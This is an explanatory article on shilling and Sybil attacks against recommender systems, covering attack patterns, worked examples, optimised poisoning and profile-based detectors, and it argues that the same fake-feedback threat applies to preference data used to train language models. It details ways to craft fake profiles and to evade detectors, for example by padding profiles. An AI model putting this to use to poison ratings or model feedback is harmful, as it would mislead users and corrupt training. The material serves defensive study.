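# Shilling attacks and Sybil detection in recommender systems, and what they teach about feedback on AI models

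## Collaborative filtering, fake accounts and feedback on language models

A shilling attack uses fake accounts to rate items on a recommender system in order to change what it recommends. Shops, film sites and news sites use recommender systems to suggest what a visitor might like next. Many of these systems rely on other visitors' ratings, so anyone who supplies ratings has some influence over the suggestions. Researchers have studied shilling attacks and defences against them since the early 2000s. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, now also collect ratings from the public and can use them to train their models, so they may face the same problem as operators of recommender systems.

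### The ratings matrix

Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the ratings of other users. It starts from a table called the ratings matrix, which has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a number in each cell where the user has rated the item. An account's profile is its row, which contains all the ratings it has given. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as Netflix's stars or the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of the TV service TiVo, from implicit feedback, which a system infers from purchases, browsing or mouse movements.

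Most of the table is empty because nobody has time to rate more than a small part of a catalogue. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) used 999,799 ratings by 7,463 users on 3,404 films from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. A full table would hold about 25.4 million ratings, so only about 4% of the cells were filled. The ratings were also unevenly spread. Among the 22 films they studied, one had no ratings, one had 7 and the most popular had 2,654. Fifty new accounts would be a small fraction of the most popular film's raters, but they would outnumber the raters of the film with 7 ratings by about seven to one.

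### Three ways to fill an empty cell

User-based methods look for people with similar tastes, the user's "neighbours", and average what they thought of the item. In the version that Lam and Riedl tested, the predicted rating p(u,i) of user u for item i is

p(u,i) = m(u) + Σ w(u,v) × [r(v,i) − m(v)] ÷ Σ |w(u,v)|

where m(u) is the average of all of u's ratings, r(v,i) is the rating that neighbour v gave the item, w(u,v) is the similarity between u and v, and both sums run over the neighbours. Subtracting m(v) corrects for the fact that some people are generous with stars and others are not. The similarity is a Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two users go above and below their own averages on the same items. Lam and Riedl used the 20 most similar users who had rated the item, ignored anyone whose similarity was under 0.1, and shrank the weight of pairs with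 few films in common, since agreement on two or three films may be chance.

Suppose Ann's ratings average 3.5 stars, and two of her neighbours have rated a film she has not seen. Ben, with similarity 0.8, gave it one star more than his average, and Carla, with similarity 0.4, gave it one star less than hers. The weighted average of their deviations is (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 1.2, or about 0.33, so Ann's predicted rating is about 3.83 stars.

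Item-based methods, which Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, introduced in 2001, compare columns instead of rows. Two items count as similar when the same people tend to rate them alike. The prediction is then an average of the user's own ratings of similar items:

p(u,i) = Σ s(i,j) × r(u,j) ÷ Σ |s(i,j)|

where s(i,j) is the similarity between items i and j, and the sums run over the items most similar to i that u has rated. To predict someone's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, in an example from Koren and colleagues, the system would look at how that person rated other war films, other Spielberg films or other films with Tom Hanks. A stranger's account has a less direct route into this formula. Its ratings never enter the average themselves and can only alter the similarities, and the attacks that Lam and Riedl tried did move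 item-based predictions much less than user-based ones.

Matrix factorisation does without neighbours. It describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, which the system works out from the ratings. For films, one of these numbers might turn out to measure something like comedy against drama, while others have no obvious meaning. The prediction is

p(u,i) = μ + b(u) + b(i) + x(u) · y(i)

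Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(u) and b(i) measure how far this user's and this item's ratings tend to be above or below it, and x(u) · y(i) multiplies the user's list by the item's list, number by number, and adds up the results. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 less, so the first three terms give an estimate of 3.9 for Joe's rating of *Titanic*. The last term adjusts this for Joe's tastes.

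The system finds the numbers by minimising the sum of squared errors over the ratings it has, plus a penalty on large values that keeps it from fitting those few ratings too closely. A common procedure goes through the ratings one at a time and, after each, adjusts the user's and the item's numbers slightly to reduce the error. A false rating changes these numbers in the same way as a sincere one. Koren and colleagues briefly mention that "adversarial users" may try to tilt the ratings of certain items. They describe an extension that multiplies each squared error by a confidence weight, so that doubtful ratings count for less. To use it against fake accounts, a site must first work out which ratings to doubt.

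### Shills and Sybils

In shilling, also called profile injection, an attacker adds fake profiles to change the predicted rating or rank of an item, known as the target item. Trying to raise the rating or rank is called pushing the item, and trying to lower it is called nuking the item.

Suppose the distributor of Ann's film opens an account whose other ratings resemble hers closely enough for a similarity of 0.8, and uses it to rate the film 1.4 stars above the account's average. The weighted deviation rises from 0.33 to (0.8 − 0.4 + 1.12) ÷ 2.0, which is 0.76, and the prediction rises from 3.83 to 4.26, nearly half a star. With 20 neighbours instead of two, a single fake account would have less effect, which is why attackers create many.

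Research on shilling attacks goes back to *Promoting Recommendations* by O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002). Lam and Riedl, who built on this group's work, credit it with showing that injected users could both push and nuke items in a user-based recommender. They also suggest that the damage could spread through honest users. Experiments by Cosley and colleagues had found that people shift their own ratings towards the prediction the system displays, whether or not it is accurate. Honest users who see a pushed prediction may therefore rate the item higher than they otherwise would.

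In computer security, a fake account is called a Sybil identity if it is one of many that a single party controls in a system that treats them as separate people. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers belonging to strangers share storage or computation. These networks guard against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines. This fails if the several machines are really one machine under several names, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. A colleague suggested the name, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

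Douceur's main result is that, without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. The only direct way for two identities to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass for ten participants. If the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker can pass for any number by reusing the same machine for each test. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help much, because if three vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as he likes.

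A website is better placed to detect fake accounts than a peer-to-peer network, because one company sees every account and every rating. But if a new account requires only an e-mail address, the company still knows little about how many people are behind its accounts.

There was some evidence for these worries. Lam and Riedl cite at least two occasions on which people abused Amazon's recommenders, and eBay users who bought good ratings from other members. Better evidence comes from Digg, a news site where users voted on articles and the most popular ones reached a front page with several million views a day. For *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009), Tran, Min and colleagues collected the site's votes from its launch in 2004 to September 2008 and looked for front-page articles whose early votes came largely from accounts with weak social links to the rest of the site. They found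 41 extreme cases and inspected 30 of them by hand. In 11 of the 30, more than 30% of the votes came from accounts registered on the day the article was submitted. Another five were advertisements, and ten showed no obvious sign of attack. The evidence is circumstantial because only the attackers knew which votes were fake, but same-day registrations on that scale are hard to explain innocently.

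People could also buy votes openly. The Next Web's *Leon Hill* (2009) described an Australian company, uSocial, that sold 200 Digg votes for $200 and used about a dozen employees and its own software to place them. Digg banned users it suspected of gaming the site, but uSocial's founder said it had not yet caught his. The wider term "coordinated raters" covers accounts that rate to a common plan, whether they belong to one person or many. It fits an operation like uSocial better than the picture of one person behind many accounts does.

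### Counting a detector's mistakes

Much of the research on defences consists of detectors, programs that flag accounts as probably fake. Three numbers describe how well a detector does. Suppose a site has 10,000 genuine accounts and an attacker adds 100 fake ones, an attack size of 1%, and that a detector produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
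| Genuine accounts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, here 80 of 280, or about 29%. So even when a detector catches most fakes and flags only a small share of genuine accounts, about seven in ten of the accounts it flags can be genuine.

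Precision also depends on how many accounts are fake. With 1,000 fake accounts instead of 100, and the same recall and false-alarm rate, the detector would flag 800 fake accounts and 200 genuine ones, for a precision of 80%. High precision in an experiment with a large attack is therefore a poor guide to precision on a site where fakes are rare. The false-alarm rate does not depend on the number of fakes, but even a low rate can affect many people. A rate of 2% on a service with 100 million genuine users would mean wrongly flagging two million of them.

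### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

A language model generates text in response to a user's request, called the prompt, and developers collect people's judgements of these responses. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. Sometimes a chatbot shows two responses to the same prompt and asks the user to pick the better one. Developers also pay people to make many such comparisons, often with written guidelines. The resulting records are called preference data, and each one contains the prompt, the response or responses, and the person's judgement.

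The usual next step is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score predicting how people would rate it. For comparisons, the standard assumption is that the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. If people rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing them, the reward model can learn to predict the probability of a thumbs-up. In both cases it generalises, so it can score responses that no one has rated.

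The developer then has the language model answer many prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the adjusted model from differing too much from the original. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the preference data directly. Either way, some users' judgments can change the responses that all later users get, including users who ask about something else.

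Someone who wanted a chatbot to praise a product or avoid a subject could thus do what the sellers of Digg votes did and submit feedback under many names. Recommender research includes detectors that look for fake profiles or for groups of accounts acting together, prediction methods that a few false ratings cannot move far, and rules that limit the influence of any one party however many accounts it opens. These defences were all developed for a matrix in which many users rate the same items. They may not all work for a language model, because only one person ever sees most of its responses.

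## How fake profiles push or bury an item

To change anyone's recommendations, a fake profile must rate the target item and resemble real profiles closely enough for the recommender to give that rating some weight. *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, by Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, sorts the items in a catalogue into four groups by their role in the profile. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack, which tries to bury it. Selected items are a few that the attacker picks for a purpose, usually because the people he wants to reach know or like them, though some attacks have none. Filler items, normally picked at random, make the profile look like an ordinary user's. The fourth group is everything else, which the profile leaves unrated.

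In experiments, each fake profile usually rates 1% to 20% of the catalogue, and the number of fake profiles is usually 1% to 15% of the number of real users. Aiolli and colleagues point out that on large services a realistic share would be far below 1%. On a service with 100 million users, 1% would mean opening a million accounts.

### Four classic patterns

The best-known attacks differ in their selected and filler items, and so in what the attacker has to find out first.

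| Pattern | Selected items | Ratings of filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random, around the average of all ratings on the site | The overall average |
| Average | None | Random, around each item's own average | The average rating of each filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, rated as high as possible | Usually as in the random pattern | Which items are popular |
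| Segment | Items that one audience likes, rated as high as possible | As low as possible | What that audience likes |

The filler ratings in a random profile are unrelated to how good the items are, so the profile resembles a real user only by chance. With many profiles, some can still be similar enough to count as that user's neighbours. If a user has rated 50 films and the fake profiles rate all of them at random, about a quarter of the fakes will correlate with that user above 0.1, the minimum that Lam and Riedl required of a neighbour.

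The average pattern works better than the random one because most people prefer widely liked films to widely disliked ones, so a profile that follows each film's average rating tends to correlate with a typical user's ratings. The attacker needs many more averages than for a random profile, but sites often display them.

A recommender can compare two users only on items that both have rated. Bandwagon profiles exploit this by including a few bestsellers. Because these items collect a large share of all ratings, the profiles overlap with almost everyone's. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues report in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005) that bandwagon profiles worked about as well as the average pattern against user-based prediction, even though an attacker can find out what is popular without any data from the site.

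In the segment pattern, the attacker targets a particular group of users rather than everyone. In an example from Mobasher and colleagues, a children's fantasy author would rather have her book recommended to Harry Potter fans than to readers of gardening books. Her fake profiles give top ratings to the Harry Potter books and to her own, which makes the profiles neighbours of the fans.

Mobasher and colleagues also distinguish the effort of gathering this knowledge from the effort of entering the ratings. Software can enter the ratings, but a site can limit how fast each account submits them. An attack that needs only a few short profiles is therefore easier to carry out and harder to notice.

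### A push on a five-user matrix

Suppose a small film site has five users, and its recommender has to predict how Ines would rate film T, the target. The last row is a fake profile that follows the average pattern.

| | A | B | C | D | T | User's average | Similarity to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | ? | 3.0 | |
| Jack | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.96 |
| Kim | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.91 |
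| Leo | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | −0.90 |
| Mia | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| Fake | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.88 |

The similarities come from each user's deviations from his or her own average on films A to D. For Ines these are +2, −1, +1 and −2, and for Jack +2, −1, +1 and −1. Multiplying them film by film and adding up gives 8. Dividing this by the square root of 10 × 7, the two sums of squared deviations, gives 0.96. (The example leaves out the correction for pairs of users with few films in common.)

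Before the attack, Ines has three neighbours, since the recommender ignores Leo's negative similarity. Jack and Kim rated T one star below their averages and Mia rated it one star above hers. The user-based formula gives

3 + (−0.96 − 0.91 + 0.73) ÷ (0.96 + 0.91 + 0.73) = 2.56

The fake profile rates T 1.6 stars above its own average, with a weight of 0.88. Adding it gives

3 + (−0.96 − 0.91 + 0.73 + 0.88 × 1.6) ÷ (0.96 + 0.91 + 0.73 + 0.88) = 3.08

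Two more copies of the same profile would raise the prediction to 3.59, a full star above the original prediction. The attacker did not need to see Ines's ratings to build the profile. He averaged the five users' ratings of each film (3.6, 2.4, 3.6 and 2.2) and rounded to whole stars. The result is more similar to Ines's profile than Mia's is. It has a similarity of −0.61 to the profile of Leo, whose tastes run against the majority's, so people like him are hard to influence this way.

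### Lam and Riedl's experiments

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average patterns on their MovieLens data. They ran 24 experiments, one for each combination of two algorithms (user-based and item-based), two patterns, two aims (push and nuke) and three numbers of fake accounts (25, 50 and 100). Even 100 fake accounts were only 1.3% of the number of real users. Each fake account gave 22 target films the highest rating to push them or the lowest to nuke them, and rated every other film in the catalogue as filler. Lam and Riedl chose such long profiles because the recommender lowered the similarity scores of users who had rated few of the same films, and earlier attacks with short profiles had done poorly against this adjustment.

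Lam and Riedl measured an attack's success partly by prediction shift, the average change in the predicted rating of the targets. A move from 2 to 3 stars counts the same as a move from 4 to 5, although only the second is likely to put a film near the top of a list. Most shops display lists rather than predicted ratings, so Lam and Riedl also counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40. They chose 40 because the median of the 137,991 MovieLens searches they examined ended within the first 40 films. Later studies often use the hit ratio, the share of users whose top recommendations (the first 10, for example) include the target.

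The push attacks had these effects:

| Attack | Prediction shift, user-based | Prediction shift, item-based | Change in top-40 appearances, user-based | Change in top-40 appearances, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random bots | 0.50 | 0.03 | +711% | +150% |
| 100 random bots | 0.83 | 0.07 | +1,649% | +229% |
| 25 average bots | 1.03 | 0.36 | +1,286% | +158% |
| 100 average bots | 1.30 | 0.47 | +1,918% | +117% |

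Adding 100 average bots raised user-based predictions for the target films by 1.30 stars on a five-star scale, and 25 were enough to raise them by 1.03. With 100 bots, the average number of target films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. Lam and Riedl describe this as a nineteen-fold increase.

Item-based predictions rose by 0.47 stars under the same attack. Item-based lists contained an average of only 0.24 target films before the attacks and still fewer than one after every push, so the large percentages for these lists represent small absolute changes. An operator who looks only at predicted ratings can also misjudge which attack is stronger. Compared with a hundred average bots, a hundred random bots moved item-based predictions less (hardly at all) but increased the targets' appearances in item-based lists more.

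Nuking also worked. A hundred average bots cut the target films' appearances by 75% in user-based recommendation lists and by 71% in item-based ones. Random bots made the targets appear more often in the item-based lists, and Lam and Riedl could not fully explain why.

Lam and Riedl repeated some of their experiments on user-based prediction with 500 neighbours instead of 20, because a reviewer suspected that the method did badly when bots could easily displace real users from a small neighbourhood. The results were nearly the same, and the larger neighbourhood was overall slightly easier to attack.

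Lam and Riedl also asked whether an operator would notice the attacks. Operators usually check a recommender's mean absolute error, the average gap between its predictions and a held-back set of real ratings. No attack raised this error by more than 0.023 stars, which is unsurprising because 22 films out of 3,404 contribute little to an average over the whole catalogue. Users were also unlikely to notice, since MovieLens rounded its predictions to half stars. Lam and Riedl still considered the evidence on this point inconclusive, because researchers often treat differences in error of about that size as significant when they compare algorithms. The bots would also have been easy to find by other means, since hardly any real person rates 3,404 films. The experiment does show that a recommender's overall accuracy can look normal while a few items are badly distorted.

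Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into user-based lists. In the attack with 100 average bots, the number of ratings a film already had accounted for 87% of the variation in how much its appearances increased. This relationship did not hold for item-based lists. A film's average rating was related to the size of the prediction shift but not to the change in appearances, and disagreement about the film made no difference. The finding about rarely rated films matters commercially because a new product has few ratings and its maker is especially keen to sell it. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were already shilling new films there, but Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of it and found none.

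### The segment attack on item-based prediction

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based prediction. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues explain its advantage in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005). Item-based prediction compares columns of the ratings matrix, each of which holds one item's ratings. An attacker can make a fake user's row resemble anyone's because he writes all of it, but he controls only part of a column because real users have already filled in the rest. The average pattern also does little to make the target resemble some items more than others, because it gives each item much the same rating in every fake profile.

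The segment pattern is designed to change the similarities between item columns. In a common version of item-based prediction, each user's contribution to the similarity of two items is the product of how far the user's ratings of them deviate from that user's average. A fake profile that gives 5 stars to the target and three horror films, and 1 star to 16 filler films, has an average of 1.8. It contributes 3.2 × 3.2, or about 10.2, to the similarity between the target and each horror film, and 3.2 × (−0.8), or about −2.6, to the similarity between the target and each filler film. After enough such profiles, the target counts as similar to horror films and to little else. The system then predicts a horror fan's rating of the target by averaging the high ratings that fan gave to horror films.

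Mobasher and colleagues tried this on a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films. They defined horror fans as people who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The attack had a modest effect on the average user but a much larger one on the fans, and a second experiment with fans of Harrison Ford's films confirmed this. In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues reported a shift of about 0.6 stars for horror fans with an attack size of 1%, or roughly ten fake profiles. User-based predictions shifted even more.

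The segment attack removed part of the item-based advantage among the users who matter most to a seller. It required little knowledge, since anyone can look up a list of popular horror films. Williams and colleagues gave every attack the number of filler items that suited it best, so the 0.6-star figure is for a well-tuned attack. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), from the same line of research, was less reassuring than Lam and Riedl. It found that user-based and item-based recommenders were both highly vulnerable to specific attacks, though systems that combine several methods might do better. Williams and colleagues had more success with a recommender that used broad groups of users instead of individual profiles.

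### Optimised and learned attacks

The classic patterns are rules of thumb, and Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) point out two weaknesses they have for an attacker in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*. Fake profiles that follow one rule resemble each other and sometimes form visible clusters, so standard techniques find them easily. The profiles are also not optimized directly for the attacker's goal, so experiments with rules may understate how much damage fake profiles could do.

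In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) calculated the fake ratings instead of choosing them by rules. They assumed an attacker who can add a limited number of profiles, each with a limited number of ratings, and searched for the ratings that would best serve the attacker's aim once the recommender had trained on them. The attacker could aim to raise or lower certain items, or to make the predictions as a whole useless. The attacker could also try to push an item while disturbing all other predictions as little as possible, which is when overall accuracy is least informative. Li and colleagues also showed that the search could favour profiles that resemble normal users, though this makes the attack somewhat weaker.

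Later work applied the same idea to recommenders based on neural networks. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), fake users equal to 5% of the real ones caused a recommender for the music site Last.fm to suggest unpopular target items to about 52.6 times more real users. Unpopular items start with very few recommendations, so a large multiple does not necessarily mean a large audience. More worryingly, a detector that looked for unusual rating patterns was effective at catching fakes from older attacks but mistook about 30% of the new attack's fakes for normal users.

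### How much an attacker can know

An attacker needs information to make these calculations. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and the ratings. They called this assumption extreme but defended it as a worst case, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The principle is a good reason not to rely on a secret algorithm, but a weaker reason to assume that the attacker has all the data, since it allows a system to depend on a secret key. Sites differ in whether they keep ratings secret. Tang and colleagues note that Amazon publishes its users' product ratings, while a service that doesn't display individual ratings gives an attacker much less information.

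An attacker who lacks access to the real recommender can build a substitute model, tune the fake profiles against it and hope that they also work on the real one. Tang and colleagues found that four earlier studies had tested their attacks only on the model used to design them. In their own tests, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on another. They also found that the earlier studies had solved the optimisation problem imprecisely, which made those attacks weaker than they could have been. These two faults bias the results in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether the early experiments overstated or understated the threat.

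The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from Aiolli and colleagues. They assumed an attacker who knows only what a program can collect from the site's pages before the site blocks it. They simulated this on seven datasets, from FilmTrust with 1,507 users to Netflix with 480,188. The program visited 0.5% of the user and item pages, and they used what it found to build random, average and bandwagon profiles, as well as profiles copied from real users. They added one fake profile for every 20 real users to a recommender based on the 40 nearest neighbours. The target was a user-rated item of above-average popularity.

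Every attack failed on the larger datasets and on BookCrossing, a book dataset with 1,891 users and far more items than users. Aiolli and colleagues considered BookCrossing the closest of the small datasets to a real service. On the tiny FilmTrust dataset, the attacks succeeded with nearly every method of collecting pages. In the small datasets generally, the attacks raised the target's predicted rating by about one star, but this usually did not bring it into the top 10.

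This is good evidence that a large prediction shift can help an attacker little, and that results from small datasets may not hold for large ones. It is weaker evidence that large sites are safe, because Aiolli and colleagues did not test optimised attacks and pushed items that were already fairly popular. Lam and Riedl had the most success with films that hardly anyone had rated. Also, if a site shows the average rating beside every item, an attacker would not have to estimate it from a small sample of pages.

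Zhang, Yuan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reverse Attack* (2021). They agreed that most earlier attacks were impractical because they required secret data, so they designed one that uses only what a site's ordinary users can see. It succeeded against all nine algorithms they tried and did better than attacks with full knowledge. They tested the attack itself only on stored datasets, for ethical reasons. They mention one earlier attack on YouTube's live recommender, which distorted only some of its functions.

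The dispute has continued. *Spattack* (2025) still describes earlier attacks as limited in effect and dependent on data that attackers often would not have, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) treats poor transfer from the stand-in to the real recommender as an unsolved problem. Newer attacks use language models to simulate users, as in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), or to run groups of accounts, as in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026). Both kinds are designed for an attacker who cannot see inside the system. The safest assumption for an operator is that secrecy makes an attack harder by an unknown amount. It protects least against the classic patterns that need little information, because no site can hide which items are popular or what horror fans like.

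## Signs of a fake rater in a single profile

Early detectors examined profiles one at a time, reducing each to a few numbers, called features, and flagging those whose numbers looked unlike ordinary users'. This seemed promising because a fake profile built from a classic attack pattern gives the target item an extreme rating, and its filler ratings follow a rule instead of anyone's taste.

### Disagreement with other raters

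The best-known feature is rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), which Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir introduced in *Preventing Shilling Attacks in Online Recommender Systems* (2005). It measures how far a user's ratings are from each item's average and gives more weight to disagreements about items that few people have rated. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, gives the formula as

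RDMA(u) = (1 ÷ n(u)) × Σ |r(u,i) − a(i)| ÷ c(i)

where n(u) is the number of items that user u has rated, r(u,i) is the user's rating of item i, a(i) is the item's average rating, c(i) is the number of ratings the item has, and the sum runs over the items the user has rated. The weighting makes sense because items with few ratings are usually the easiest to push.

Suppose the target has 4 ratings with an average of 2 stars. A fake profile gives it 5 stars and rates 9 filler items one star away from their averages. Each filler has 1,000 ratings. The target contributes 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 to the sum and each filler contributes 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001, so the profile's RDMA is (0.75 + 0.009) ÷ 10, or 0.076. A genuine user who rates all ten items one star away from their averages scores (0.25 + 0.009) ÷ 10, or 0.026. A threshold between the two scores would flag the fake profile.

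If the fake profile has 99 fillers instead of 9, its score falls to (0.75 + 0.099) ÷ 100, or 0.0085, about a third of the genuine user's. The score falls because the formula averages the suspicious rating with 99 unremarkable ones.

Williams also uses two variants. Weighted deviation from mean agreement (WDMA) divides each disagreement by c(i) squared, which makes rarely rated items count for even more. Weighted degree of agreement (WDA) is the sum in the RDMA formula without the division by n(u). In the example they give these scores:

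| Profile | RDMA | WDMA | WDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake with 9 fillers | 0.076 | 0.0188 | 0.76 |
| Fake with 99 fillers | 0.0085 | 0.0019 | 0.85 |
| Genuine user, same ten items | 0.026 | 0.0063 | 0.26 |

Padding also defeats WDMA, but not WDA, which doesn't divide by profile length. However, WDA penalises people who rate a lot. A film enthusiast who has rated 60 obscure films, each of which has 50 ratings in total, and who differs from each film's average by one star, scores 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, more than either fake.

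The example leaves out how the attack shifts the target's own average, sometimes by a lot. If ten fake profiles each give the target 5 stars, it has 14 ratings and an average of 4.14. Each fake rating is now only 0.86 stars from the average, and a fake profile with 9 fillers has an RDMA of about 0.007. A genuine user who gave the target one star is now 3.14 stars from the average and scores 0.023, so that user looks more suspicious than the fakes.

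Padding hides a fake only if the fillers are popular. A random sample of a catalogue includes many items with few ratings, and each of these adds noticeably to the sum when the fake's rating differs from the item's average. This probably explains why, in Williams's experiments with randomly chosen fillers, RDMA and its variants were generally most informative about the longest profiles. Padding can also weaken an attack. *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2020) simulated a random attack on a film with an average of 1.9 stars and found that longer profiles could result in the film being recommended to fewer users, because the extra random ratings made the fakes less similar to real users.

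### Similarity, length and contrast

Chirita and colleagues also proposed the degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim), the average similarity between a profile and the k profiles most similar to it:

DegSim(u) = Σ w(u,v) ÷ k

They expected fakes to score high, since an attacker designs them to resemble many users. Williams found that short average-pattern profiles did score unusually high, but long random ones scored unusually low because their ratings correlated with hardly anyone's. The feature worked worst for profiles about as long as those of most genuine users. Williams therefore added a second version that used only the two nearest neighbours and discounted those with few rated items in common.

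A profile's length can be a sign that it is fake, since few people have the patience to rate a large part of a catalogue. The feature LengthVar is the difference between a profile's number of ratings and the average, divided by the sum of the squares of these differences over all users. The divisor is the same for everyone, so the feature ranks profiles by how far their length is from average. It would have exposed Lam and Riedl's bots, which rated every film. But in the smaller MovieLens dataset that Williams used, with 943 users and 100,000 ratings, the average user has rated 106 films, so a fake profile that rates about 6% of the 1,682 films has almost exactly the average length.

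These features are generic, in that they do not assume a particular attack. Williams found them insufficient for telling fakes from eccentric but genuine users, especially when profiles were short. Other features look for the structure of a known pattern. MeanVar, for the average pattern, treats each item with the highest possible rating in turn as the suspected target, and calculates how closely the remaining ratings follow the items' averages:

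MeanVar(u) = Σ [r(u,i) − a(i)]² ÷ (n(u) − 1)

The detector leaves the suspected target out of the sum and keeps the suspect that gives the lowest value. For nuke attacks, it tries the items with the lowest possible rating. In the five-user matrix with film T, the fake profile gives 5 stars only to T. Its other four ratings differ from the films' averages by 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so its MeanVar is 0.52 ÷ 4 = 0.13. Using the averages from before the attack, Jack scores 0.48, Ines 0.59 and Leo, whose tastes run against the majority's, 3.23. Kim and Mia gave nothing 5 stars, so they have no suspected target. The fake profile stands out because its ratings are closer to the averages than any real user's.

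In a random profile, by contrast, the filler ratings barely correlate with the items' averages, while most people's ratings correlate somewhat. A detector for both patterns therefore has to flag people who agree with the majority either unusually closely or unusually little.

The filler mean target difference (FMTD) is meant to detect the segment pattern. It is the user's highest rating minus the average of all their lower ratings. A profile that gives 5 stars to the target and a few horror films and 1 star to everything else scores 4, the maximum on a five-star scale. Williams then subtracts the average FMTD across all users. A genuine user who gives only 5 stars or 1 star would get the same score.

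Williams compared the features by information gain, which measures in bits how much a feature reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. Each simulated attack had a size of 5%. At that size, a feature that perfectly separated fake profiles from genuine ones would score about 0.28 bits. The figures are averages over eight profile lengths, from 3% of the catalogue to all of it.

| Feature | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment |
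|---|---|---|---|---|
| LengthVar | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
| WDMA | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.229 |
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| WDA | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.234 | 0.246 |
| DegSim, 450 neighbours | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| FMTD | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.276 |
| MeanVar | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.222 |

FMTD separates segment profiles almost perfectly, as expected of a feature built from the attack's definition. MeanVar does poorly on the average pattern, which it was designed to detect. The high scores for profile length are less impressive than they look, because five of the eight lengths cover at least 20% of the catalogue, or more than 330 films, and an attacker doesn't need to write profiles that long.

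### Classifiers trained on simulated attacks

No single feature catches every pattern, so Burke, Mobasher, Williams and their colleagues at DePaul University combined features in a supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell fake profiles from genuine ones. They tested versions of this approach in several papers, including *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*. They had no examples of fake profiles from actual attacks, so they generated their own and added them to MovieLens data, which they assumed contained no attacks.

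Williams and colleagues got the best results from the narrowest version, a decision tree that used only WDA and FMTD. A decision tree sorts profiles by a series of yes-or-no tests. They trained it on segment attacks aimed at one group of fans and tested it on segment attacks aimed at horror fans, with an attack size of 1%. On average over the eight profile lengths, the tree caught all 9 fakes and wrongly flagged 0.7 of 943 genuine users, a recall of 100% and a precision of about 93%. The tree could recognise the pattern when the attacker picked different films, but this test did not include a different pattern.

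Williams's thesis describes a broader version with 15 features. Williams split the MovieLens data in half, trained the classifier on the first half with 19 simulated attacks added, and tested it on the second half. The training attacks included push and nuke attacks, with profiles that covered between 3% and 100% of the catalogue. At an attack size of 1%, the classifier easily found random and bandwagon profiles of every length, but average and segment profiles were harder to find when they were short.

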